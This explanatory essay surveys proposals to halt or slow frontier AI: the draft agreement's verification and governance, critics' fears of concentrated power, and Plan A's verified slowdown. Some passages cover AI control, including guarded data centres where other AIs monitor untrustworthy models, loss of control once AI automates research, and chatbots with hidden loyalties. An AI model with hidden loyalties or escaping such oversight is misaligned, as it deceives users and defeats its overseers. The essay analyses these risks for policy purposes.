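Research leaves less physical evidence than a data centre, so this part of the agreement relies heavily on watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the top conferences attract about 70,000 people. They think the number of people who could contribute to frontier research is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands. American and Chinese officials would interview these researchers, including those who had left the field, and each researcher's own government could supervise the interview. The agency could also track where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, which might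 well include Larkfield.

Anyone who reported a violation in good faith would be entitled to protection from retaliation, and member countries would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

Scher's paper lists 28 measures for verifying or supporting research restrictions. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation. They could also use existing intelligence services and require several employees of each organisation to sign statements that nobody there was doing prohibited research. Other measures include AI systems that review a company's code, monitoring software on researchers' work computers, lie detectors and sting operations. An automated code review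 could protect trade secrets by showing inspectors only suspicious findings, but the inspectors would have to be sure that it worked well and that nobody had tampered with it.

Scher guesses that a legal ban alone would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, since most people and companies obey the law. This informal estimate depends on how seriously people take the threat of punishment. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify compliance beyond that, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

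### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and might later admit others. The council would appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, set its budget and have the power to amend the agreement. It would make these decisions by consensus, and any member could veto a decision of the technical body. Other countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and would keep decisions fast.

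The consensus rule could also make inspections less useful. Any country in the agreement may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the council calling for one. The draft allows up to 20 a year in each country. But the council must approve every inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. This is a serious gap because these two countries are the most likely to be able to run a large secret project. Scher and colleagues partly make up for it by letting both run their own verification programmes, using their intelligence services and everything the technical body learns. Blocking an inspection would also look suspicious.

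*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give more countries a role in governance. Its council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected from different regions. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, so no single country could block one. Every country in the treaty would also have a vote in a conference that sets overall policy. The technical rules are similar, which suggests that the monitoring could work under different political arrangements.

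### What is feasible now

Verification by people is much closer to ready than verification by new hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research and development. But physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors with access to a data centre could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

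*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, based on a review of the research and interviews with 18 experts. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. Each layer could in principle verify compliance without the others, so a country that defeated one might still be caught by another. But the technical layers still need substantial development before governments could rely on them, and nobody knows how well the other three would work against a loyal and secretive team.

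Baker and colleagues considered projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Their cautious optimism therefore applies much more to monitoring Larkfield's data centre than to searching the world for clusters the size of the one at its head office.

Some monitoring tools may be ready early because the United States already needs them to enforce its export controls on AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, identify methods that could be in use within about a year. One measures how long a chip takes to reply to trusted servers in known places, which limits how far away it can be. On-site inspections are also effective but expensive. They may also be open to deception, as a 2026 chip-smuggling indictment alleges that the accused deceived inspectors. The US agency responsible for these controls has outdated technology and a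 small budget. Avellar and Grunewald think that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully solve its problems, so they recommend using private auditors. A global halt would require far more inspectors than export controls.

Technical monitoring could eventually be less intrusive than having foreign inspectors read a company's data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device calculates a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of all the data that passes through. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, which do not reveal the data. They can later select records at random and require the company to send the originals to a secure facility, where computers check them against the fingerprints and the company's declarations.

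Random checks can detect even rare falsification. If Larkfield had falsified one record in every thousand, the chance of finding at least one false record in 3,200 checks would be 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But the device would only provide evidence about a known data centre. Other methods would still have to establish whether the declared work was legal and whether there were undeclared data centres.

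Koopmanschap and Barten consider undeclared data centres the weakest point in the system. Satellites can reliably find facilities with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but below that size, the smaller a facility is, the harder it is to tell from an ordinary building. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The satellite estimate comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide their facilities.

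The smallest facility that satellites can reliably find is over 600 times larger than the draft's limit of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and they would rely on sales records, informants and police work to find them. With enough political support, governments could probably start monitoring the largest known data centres quickly, but they could not yet be confident of finding every cluster the draft covers.

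### The powers the agreement would create

If governments adopted the draft as written, it would give these powers to the following bodies:

- The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could amend the agreement, order challenge inspections and limit the world's production of AI chips. It could disable chips remotely if they had the necessary hardware. It could also make a country that left the agreement give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.
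- The American and Chinese governments could each veto the technical body's decisions, refuse permission for any monitored training run, interview researchers in other member countries and see all the information that the technical body collects.
- The Coalition Technical Body could examine training code and data, pause monitored training runs, approve or refuse chip transfers, order owners to turn off their chips and decide which research was legal.
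- The head of the technical body could change the limits on training, cluster size and research for up to 30 days in urgent cases, before the council had approved the change.
- Every member government would have to locate AI chips within its borders, move privately owned clusters into monitored facilities where necessary and punish prohibited research. It could also impose sanctions on violators and, as a last resort, use force.

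## The case that enforcing a halt would concentrate power

Critics argue that the powers needed to enforce a halt could lead to the kind of permanent dictatorship that many of its supporters fear. They give several arguments, and answering one sometimes strengthens another.

### Abuse by governments that are becoming less democratic

Supporters of slowing AI often describe a choice between accepting a very large risk of extinction at the current pace and slowing down to get the benefits of AI a little later. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by the blogger thedavidsj, objects that slowing down has its own risks, which depend on how governments enforce it. Thedavidsj reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips, and still supports some of those controls.

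Whoever controlled the world's compute would hold great power, because compute is so important and the controls would have to be severe. Governments would be creating this power while elected leaders in some countries are removing the checks on their own authority. Such leaders would be more likely to use the controls to stay in office permanently. The post warns that the resulting society could be worse than extinction, because it might involve vast suffering.

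Suppose a halt lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by r percentage points but raises the chance of permanent dictatorship by t points, and that the dictatorship would be k times as bad as the catastrophe. Ignoring other drawbacks, the halt is worthwhile only if r is greater than k × t. If t is 10, an alignment pessimist who expects r to be 70 could support a halt even if dictatorship were three times as bad, while someone who expects r to be 5 could not support it even if the two were equally bad. The author thinks the risks from draconian controls are probably significantly greater than the risks they would prevent, but the post gives no figures, so it is a better argument for including t than for believing that t is large.

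Scher and colleagues expect a race to superintelligence to concentrate power even more than enforcing a halt would. They also point out that many of the powers in their draft are not new. The American government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and carries out extensive surveillance, including of Americans.

These precedents show that a democracy can hold such powers for decades without becoming a dictatorship. They are less reassuring about a government that is already escaping its constraints, because it would add these powers to the ones it already has.

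### Chips that everyone uses

People who think chip controls are reasonable often compare them with controls on uranium. thedavidsj replies that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity. Electricity has countless uses, but inspectors don't need to know anything about the homes and factories a power station supplies to check that it is not diverting its fuel.

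AI chips are general-purpose. The same chip might help a hospital read scans, a studio make a film or a company train a dangerous model, so checking how people use chips can mean checking what they are doing. The author spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the excessively risky uses and preserve nearly everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

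Parts of the draft agreement support this objection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nothing clearly separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their rules cover any cluster above the size limit that someone could configure for AI, including every supercomputer. A weather service might face inspections even if it had no interest in AI. They also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude harmless software such as spellcheckers.

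Scott Alexander answers this kind of complaint in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He defends Plan A, a proposal by the research group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres would also have to protect themselves against hackers and publish basic information about their training runs.

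Alexander compares these rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies also have to register and accept inspections. The paperwork infuriates doctors and patients, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people's lives are no less free. His rough guess is that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation to about the 95th. A chip expert's estimate was 20th to 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was 60th to 97th.

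He also argues that inspectors would have little interest in ordinary computers. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one. Plan A estimates that training a frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could organise secretly. The largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, even though it used specialised AI chips.

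Alexander adds that people already live with more monitoring than they realise. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules requiring some chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security, and hardly anyone objected. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada that February, it emerged that about a dozen OpenAI employees had earlier discussed whether to report the killer's ChatGPT conversations to the police. Plan A would stop consumer AI services from keeping such data, so stricter rules for chips could come with more privacy for users.

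The medicine comparison only partly supports Alexander's argument. American pharmacies record each sale of a controlled drug in a database that doctors across the state can read, so this system does track the product to its final user. Alexander himself mentions that the ban on cocaine led to police raids and street searches. Like the regulation of medicine, a halt would involve a small number of factories and large companies, which are easy to regulate, but like the cocaine ban, it would forbid something that some people badly want to do, in this case research.

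Alexander and the critics are also discussing different tasks. Inspectors can enforce a limit on training largely without reading what people ask AI models. But to stop people using an existing model for banned research, someone would have to read their questions. The uranium objection is therefore fairly weak against a limit on training but strong against monitoring how people use models, which a halt would increasingly need.

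Astral Codex Ten also concedes that Plan A would directly reduce freedom by banning the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from 2030. To compensate, the plan would require companies to publish their methods so that others with enough compute could build similar systems. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the publishing requirement.

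### No free countries left outside

The economist Bryan Caplan provides the classic argument against giving any authority power over the whole world. In his chapter "The totalitarian threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he considers why the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century did not last longer. The Soviet Union and China changed after Stalin and Mao died, because some of their successors no longer believed in the system. Unbearable policies were not the cause, since Stalin and Mao held power most securely while millions of their people were starving.

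Caplan thinks comparison with the outside world was probably the main reason for this loss of faith. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A dictatorship can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it cannot borrow new ideas, and it may eventually become so weak that its neighbours can easily remove it. A totalitarian world government would have no better society for its officials to envy and no rival to overtake it, so it could stagnate indefinitely.

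The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people could no longer "vote with their feet" under a world government, because there would be nowhere else to go.

Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could lead people to create a world government. He gives the example of a global environmental agency, which would have to control much of its members' economic policy to achieve its aims and might gradually become a political union. An agency that controlled the computers used by banks, hospitals and armies might develop in the same way.

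Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve guesswork. In a 2008 summary on the economics website Econlib, he wrote that readers whom the chapter made afraid for their own future were taking it too seriously.

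The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book, is more willing to accept a powerful world authority. His vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, is that some future technology may be so destructive that civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, a single country that failed to police its citizens would endanger all the others, so Bostrom thinks safety might require near-total surveillance everywhere. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, at perhaps $140 per person a year.

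Bostrom accepts that this could make despots harder to overthrow, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. But he argues that the risk may be worth taking if the alternative is devastation. A system designed carefully in calm conditions might even make tyranny less likely, if it kept governments from creating a harsher one in a panic. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh the costs overall.

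Caplan partly agrees. He writes that if humanity is "really doomed without decisive action", a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. So his argument cannot persuade a convinced alignment pessimist, though it should worry someone who wants a halt as a precaution against a much smaller risk.

Caplan and Bostrom disagree more sharply about whether democracy would make a world government safe. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy but might become totalitarian once no free country remained outside it.

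The direct reply to Caplan is that a halt need not create a world government. Under the draft agreement, member countries would keep their own armies, taxes, borders and elections. Officials in a dictatorship could still compare it with freer countries, and its citizens could still try to leave. Caplan's own estimate of the risk is only 0.1 per cent if the number of countries stays the same, although he was not considering an agency with power over the world's computers.

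A halt would remove a narrower kind of competition. No country could legally host frontier AI research, and the draft's restrictions on selling chips would put any government that stayed outside at a disadvantage. If the authority's rules about AI were foolish or unfair, there would be no working alternative to show that other rules were better. That is a real harm, but a much smaller one than the loss of every free country.

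### A halt that ends badly

In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that a truly global pause was very unlikely and that even a successful one would do more harm than good, because the institutions enforcing it would make permanent global tyranny more likely. Belrose did not develop this point but referred readers to Quintin Pope and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of MIRI). Barnett's concern was that a pause might never end. Belrose was also optimistic about alignment, and so expected less benefit from a pause to offset the risk of tyranny.

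Belrose's more original argument concerns a halt that ends suddenly. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing that a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. If governments stopped AI training but let chips keep improving at that rate, the same budget would buy 2^(t/2.5) times as much computing after t years, or 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times after twenty.

When the halt ended, developers could use all this extra power at once. Belrose expected that without a halt, AI would improve in fairly small steps, which would give people time to correct mistakes. After a sudden end, one or a few systems might leap far ahead of the rest, and those systems, or the people in charge of them, could gain enormous power. A halt meant to prevent a dangerous concentration of power might only delay it and make it more abrupt.

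The draft agreement's limits on chip research and production would reduce this danger. Scher and colleagues oppose lifting the restrictions suddenly, and their possible conditions for lifting them include several years of successful alignment research, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project.

These measures answer much of the argument about chips, but they give the authority even more power, because it would have to control how people design and manufacture chips as well as how they use them. Ending the halt carefully also depends on politics. Belrose expected the decision to end it to become a partisan fight with little connection to the state of safety research. If the agreement collapsed instead, the countries with the most chips could resume development first. Scher and colleagues admit that a country with large data centres might need little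 time to build superintelligence after breaking the rules. They considered destroying all AI chips, which could give other governments a decade or more to react, but decided that the benefits of using the chips were too great to give up.

Belrose mostly had in mind a pause that some countries refused to join and that did not restrict chip development. The argument about a sudden end is therefore weaker against the draft agreement, as long as the agreement holds.

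### Rule by two governments

Power can be dangerously concentrated without a world government. The draft gives the United States and China a veto over every monitored training run, so either could stop a Brazilian hospital from training a large medical model. Together they could dismiss the head of the technical body and decide which other countries could join the council's discussions. Both would also have to agree before anyone sold equipment for making AI chips, even to another member.

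The United States and China also lead the world in AI, so they have a commercial and military interest in keeping others behind. An agreement that stopped everyone at the present level might serve that interest by preserving their lead.

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without both the United States and China, and that the draft centralises only what is necessary. Because the council decides by consensus, neither government could direct it alone. Both would also have to obey the same training limits as everyone else. In this respect the draft is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to acquire them.

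The consensus rule protects the two governments from each other better than it protects anyone else from both of them. Although they are rivals, they could still agree to refuse technology to a third country. Caplan thinks totalitarianism could also be stable in a world divided among a few totalitarian states, because none of them would look bad by comparison. Having two powers in charge would be no protection if both became despotic and other countries depended on them.

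A larger council would make collusion harder, and the version of the treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book has one with 15 members. But the United States and China might refuse to let other governments outvote them on matters that so closely affect their security. A two-country council would leave the two of them in control, which may make it easier to create but is also why critics dislike it.

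### Power to forbid and power to use

All these arguments depend partly on what kind of power the authority would have. The power to forbid AI is much less dangerous than the power to command a superintelligence, and an agency that stops everyone from building one would not gain one itself. If the agency's leaders wanted to crush a protest, they would still need police officers and soldiers, who might refuse. An obedient superintelligence could perhaps do those jobs itself.

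However, governments that can forbid AI development could also reserve it for themselves. The draft lets the technical body approve exceptions to the training limits for medical technology, safety tests and anything else its head considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. If both governments wanted a better system for watching dissidents, they could approve it for themselves while denying everyone else the means to build anything similar. Lighter inspection of military sites would make such a project easier to hide.

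A government could also exploit its control without using AI. Suppose a small country runs its hospitals and tax system on AI and often votes against the great powers at the United Nations. The great powers could find fault with its data centres and offer to overlook the problem if it changed its votes. The same tactic could work on companies at home. Larkfield, the imaginary company with 20,000 chips, must switch them off if inspectors cannot be confident about what the chips are doing. Larkfield would struggle to challenge that judgement, even if the real reason for it was that the company's chatbot had embarrassed a minister.

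The most direct way a halt could concentrate power is for a government to seize the chips. The draft leaves chips in private ownership but concentrates them in known places so that governments can watch and disable them more easily, which also makes them easier to seize. A government that took over Larkfield's data centre and expelled the inspectors could train a model with a hundred times the permitted compute in about two months. Other countries would probably notice the expulsion at once, but they would have to act quickly.

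Even a perfectly enforced halt would leave governments free to use the AI that already exists. A police state could still use it to read messages and recognise faces, though it could not count on the AI getting better at these tasks.

### What safeguards can and cannot do

Scher and colleagues suggest that shared international control, narrow legal authority and transparency would reduce the danger of abuse. They also want inspection methods that reveal as little private information as possible.

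Shared control can stop one government from capturing the international agency, but how well it works depends on which decisions require agreement. If either the United States or China can veto a large training run, neither can use the agency to race ahead. But if either can also switch off existing services, each can threaten the other's economy. Plan A would eventually put software in chips that would let either government shut them down at any time. Under the draft, by contrast, the council would have to agree before any chips were disabled remotely, which protects ordinary users better but could let a violator delay its own punishment.

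The fear of backsliding is about what governments do to their own citizens, and shared control does little to protect those citizens because international vetoes mainly protect governments. Every member would need a domestic agency with the power to punish banned research. If an American president used that agency against a political opponent, China would have no obvious reason to intervene. The United States would also have no obvious reason to intervene if China arrested an inconvenient scientist.

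Narrow legal authority is meant to fill this gap. For example, the law could allow inspectors to check for illegal training but forbid them to pass on anything else they found. The draft defines its research restrictions fairly narrowly, but it treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Scher and colleagues also suggest that countries might consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. If they did, a hostile prosecutor could use the draft's broad definition to bring that charge against a developer who had only broken a compute limit.

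Legal limits also need courts that will enforce them. Scher and colleagues cite several American laws as evidence that governments can restrict research, but the same laws show how long such powers can go unchecked. A 1946 law made certain information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, but later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violated freedom of speech. Until 1996, the United States also used its arms-export rules to restrict the wider use of cryptography, which protects ordinary people's communications.

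Transparency would help journalists, voters and other governments notice abuse. The technical body could publish its rules and every refusal, with reasons. It could not safely publish everything, because the exact locations of chips would help thieves and details of training runs might reveal trade secrets. The draft would also keep much of what researchers said in interviews confidential, which would protect them but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials are harassing them. Publicizing abuse also achieves little if nobody can remove the officials responsible.

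With the fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues designed, inspectors could check samples of a company's records without being able to browse all its customers' conversations. Privacy-preserving checks like this would make it much harder to turn an inspection system into political surveillance, but they wouldn't limit officials' power to order a company to turn off its chips.

Bostrom proposes a monitoring system that works only when several independent parties consent and shows each party only the information it needs. He thinks this may be technically possible but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice. He also warns that a system of control is risky even if its creators never intend to use it, because a later government may decide to. An off switch would carry some of that risk as soon as it was ready.

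## The case for a verified slowdown instead of a stop

Plan A, the proposal whose chip rules Scott Alexander defends, calls for a verified slowdown. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a long scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is meant to address both critics' fear of the governments that would enforce a halt and supporters' fear of whoever wins the race to superintelligence.

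Larsen, Dean and four co-authors wrote the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast, so it assumes that American leaders choose wisely. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that everyone else behaves naturally, even if that means trying to thwart America. The scenario is therefore more useful for seeing how a deal might work than for judging whether Washington would want one. The co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), an interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours.

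### Why the plan treats monopoly as a danger of its own

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author who used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, ranked the dangers in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. He put loss of control first and concentration of power second, followed by a world war, mass unemployment and bioterrorism.

According to Kokotajlo, the two worst dangers both start when a company hands its AI research over to AI. Each generation of AI would then build and align the next, faster and faster, and Kokotajlo thinks even today's models are not aligned. The company could lose control at some point and might not find out until too late. If it kept control, its chief executive would command an army of superintelligences while competitors were still months behind. Kokotajlo therefore calls this kind of automation a "power grab" even if it is perfectly safe.

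Preventing a runaway process of this kind would reduce both dangers, but a slowdown could still leave all the advanced AI in one place. Having several competing companies would not solve this if they were all American, because a president could nationalise them all. Plan A therefore aims to have companies in several countries reach the frontier at about the same time. Plan A includes these measures specifically to prevent monopoly, whereas MIRI's case for a halt counts protection from monopoly as a further benefit of a policy aimed at misalignment.

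### What would happen between 2030 and 2040

The deal starts much as MIRI's draft agreement does, with the two governments tracking chips and inspecting data centres. After a temporary stop, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba resume training under a ceiling on how capable their models may be. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and rate.

In the mid-2030s development stops again, when AIs are roughly as capable as the best human experts. Companies put enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Because nobody assumes the AIs are trustworthy, they run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander notes that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the stop comes before anyone builds one. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the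 stop can continue indefinitely under the plan.

The economy would still change quickly during this slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37 in the scenario, and that governments have to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend". Plan A thus keeps much of the benefit that a halt would give up, provided that AI can transform the economy so quickly. Séb Krier, a critic who works at an AI company, doubts that it can. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) quotes his complaint that the plan moves too fast from AI that can perform tasks to robots that can legally and reliably replace almost all workers.

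### Spreading capability while slowing it

The plan's main tool for preventing a monopoly is what it calls total research transparency. Data centres that train new models would publish their work, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers would keep conversations private.

If the leading companies published their methods, companies that were behind could copy them and catch up. Outside scientists could look for dangerous practices without waiting for a regulator to notice them. They could also look for hidden loyalties, such as a chatbot with 100 million users quietly favouring its owner's preferred candidate. Kokotajlo adds that publication would make it easier to see whether a government was punishing one company for something it let another do.

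Publication also slows research down, because a company gains little from spending billions on a better training method if its competitors can use it at once. The AI Futures Project calls this "a feature, not a bug", because nobody can take back an algorithm once it is widely known. The plan favors progress from additional chips, which governments can count and, if necessary, destroy.

Under the plan, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 per cent and everyone else's from 12 to 45 per cent. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives these figures from the plan.

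The plan's ban on new open-weight models limits this spread. The ban is meant to keep terrorists from stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model and secret projects from building on it.

### Plan S, the full shutdown

*AI 2040* also describes Plan S, in which the United States and China agree to shut down frontier development altogether. It takes this option seriously and favors a version in which development resumes after the world has spent several years working out a safe way forward.

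Plan A's supporters prefer it to a shutdown mainly because they expect a shutdown deal to break down. Alexander's examples are the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades until the last of them expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted little more than two years. If a shutdown collapsed and the time had been wasted, the race would start again. Secret projects are another reason not to wait too long. The plan's calculations suggest that a government that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips would need somewhat more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Training a dangerous model may also become cheap enough to escape inspection.

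These are good reasons to use the time well, but they apply to Plan A too. Its deal also has to last a decade, through several changes of president and radical economic change.

Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even under Plan A, and thinks that losing control is more likely than not in a race. Suppose the risk in a race is 60 per cent, and that a shutdown is perfectly safe if it lasts but leads straight back to the race if it collapses. Plan S is then safer than Plan A only if its chance of collapse is below 0.15 ÷ 0.6, or 25 per cent. An alignment pessimist might instead put the risk at 80 per cent under Plan A and 98 per cent in a race. On those estimates, Plan S is safer unless its chance of collapse is above about 82 per cent. Pessimists can therefore agree that a shutdown will probably fail and still reasonably prefer it.

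This helps explain why Kokotajlo does not rule Plan S out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98 per cent if the leading laboratories kept making progress, and thought the most promising alignment research needed hardly any compute. Kokotajlo called this position reasonable and said Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". If extra chips and smarter AIs do not help with alignment, Plan A's decade of controlled progress adds danger with little benefit.

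Plan S may also protect freedom better. Replying to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical blog post, one of the plan's co-authors wrote that only Plan S had a serious claim to being less frightening than Plan A on surveillance. The co-author also acknowledged that Plan S might do more to prevent concentrated power, since human-level AI concentrates power by default. Both advantages would shrink if enforcing a shutdown required monitoring how people used existing models, as it eventually might under MIRI's draft.

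People also disagree about what the extra time would be used for. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that making people smarter would help them solve alignment. In reply to a similar suggestion, a co-author of Plan A said that raising intelligence across the whole population would take at least 40 years. Many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very clever, so more intelligence might not make anyone more careful.

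### The objection that research would continue

Supporters of a halt object that Plan A controls the chips but lets people keep looking for better algorithms. Somebody might find and publish a method so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which would make the limits on data centres useless. The commenter who gave the 98 per cent figure wants governments to restrict AI knowledge as they have restricted knowledge of military radar and nuclear weapons. Researchers would need security clearances and would face criminal penalties for sharing what they knew.

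The plan's supporters replied that governments could ban dangerous lines of research, and that publication would show them which lines existed. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system was safe. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not make an efficient algorithm harmless. If only the US and Chinese governments had it, each could run it on hidden chips, and the deal would depend on both being too frightened to try. The objector agreed that extinction would still be very likely in that case, but defended secrecy as a way to gain time.

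That leaves much to the regulators. According to a podcast host in the discussion, Romeo Dean, another co-author, conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would have to depend mainly on regulation rather than transparency. A different commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a method meant to make its chatbot smoother, and academics noticing that the chatbot also seems cleverer. The American agency has 200 staff and a pile of unrelated complaints. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The commenter guessed that such rules could slow progress by a factor of two at most. Algorithms are harder to regulate than chips because inspectors can count chips but must judge whether an algorithm is dangerous.

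The same commenter would rather destroy the factories that make advanced chips and the machines needed to build new ones. If the deal then collapsed, the race could not resume at full speed for 10 to 20 years. A co-author called this "plausibly as good or better than Plan A" but worried that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips, which would matter little in a world full of inspected data centres, might be decisive in one that had given up on AI. The commenter answered that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and the project would have nowhere to buy replacements.

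### What happens if the deal collapses

Davidson objects to the chips that Plan A would allow companies to build. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson compares this compute to dry tinder, because developers could use all of it at once if the deal broke down. Belrose makes a similar argument about a pause that ends suddenly.

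The size of the problem depends on how much faster research goes with more chips. Davidson uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase then makes it 5², or 25, times as fast, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033. A ten-thousandfold increase makes it 5⁴, or 625, times as fast, so it would take 14 hours in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of three times as fast for each tenfold increase. On that guess, the explosion would take about six weeks in 2033 and four and a half days in 2040, which would still leave governments little time to react.

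Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". New data centres would contain switches that let either government destroy the other's chips. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If the rival tried to, the owner would presumably destroy the chips first, leaving the world with roughly as much compute as it had before the deal.

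Davidson doubts that governments would go through with destroying data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to fire first and suffer retaliation. Similarly, neither side would want to destroy the other's data centres and lose its own, so the fear of retaliation might protect a country that cheats. The cheat could also copy its models and discoveries elsewhere before its chips were destroyed. Robots could soon rebuild what was lost, so the other side would have to destroy factories too, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems make the decision without human approval, though many people would find that as alarming as the original problem.

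A slowdown could instead freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Davidson leans towards starting this way, since governments could add chips later much more easily than they could persuade people to destroy valuable ones. But improved algorithms can leak to secret projects, and the resulting models might reason in ways that people cannot read. A slowdown therefore has to let either chips accumulate, which worries Davidson, or algorithms, which worries supporters of a halt. MIRI's draft restricts both, which is safer if the agreement collapses but requires the wider authority that critics of a halt object to.

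### Whether the parties would accept the bargain

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains how governments would watch and punish each other but not how they would settle disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China gives way. The post notes that countries sign agreements largely to avoid such contests. The World Trade Organization, for example, has procedures meant to produce different results from a test of strength. Few governments would give a rival power over their economies without knowing how disputes would be resolved.

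A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even an unstructured deal would improve on the present race. Plan A has this gap partly because it aims to avoid creating an authority that could abuse its power. It has no global regulator, and each country supervises its own companies. MIRI's draft can settle more disputes because it has a council, voting rules and an international agency, but critics fear it because of those same institutions.

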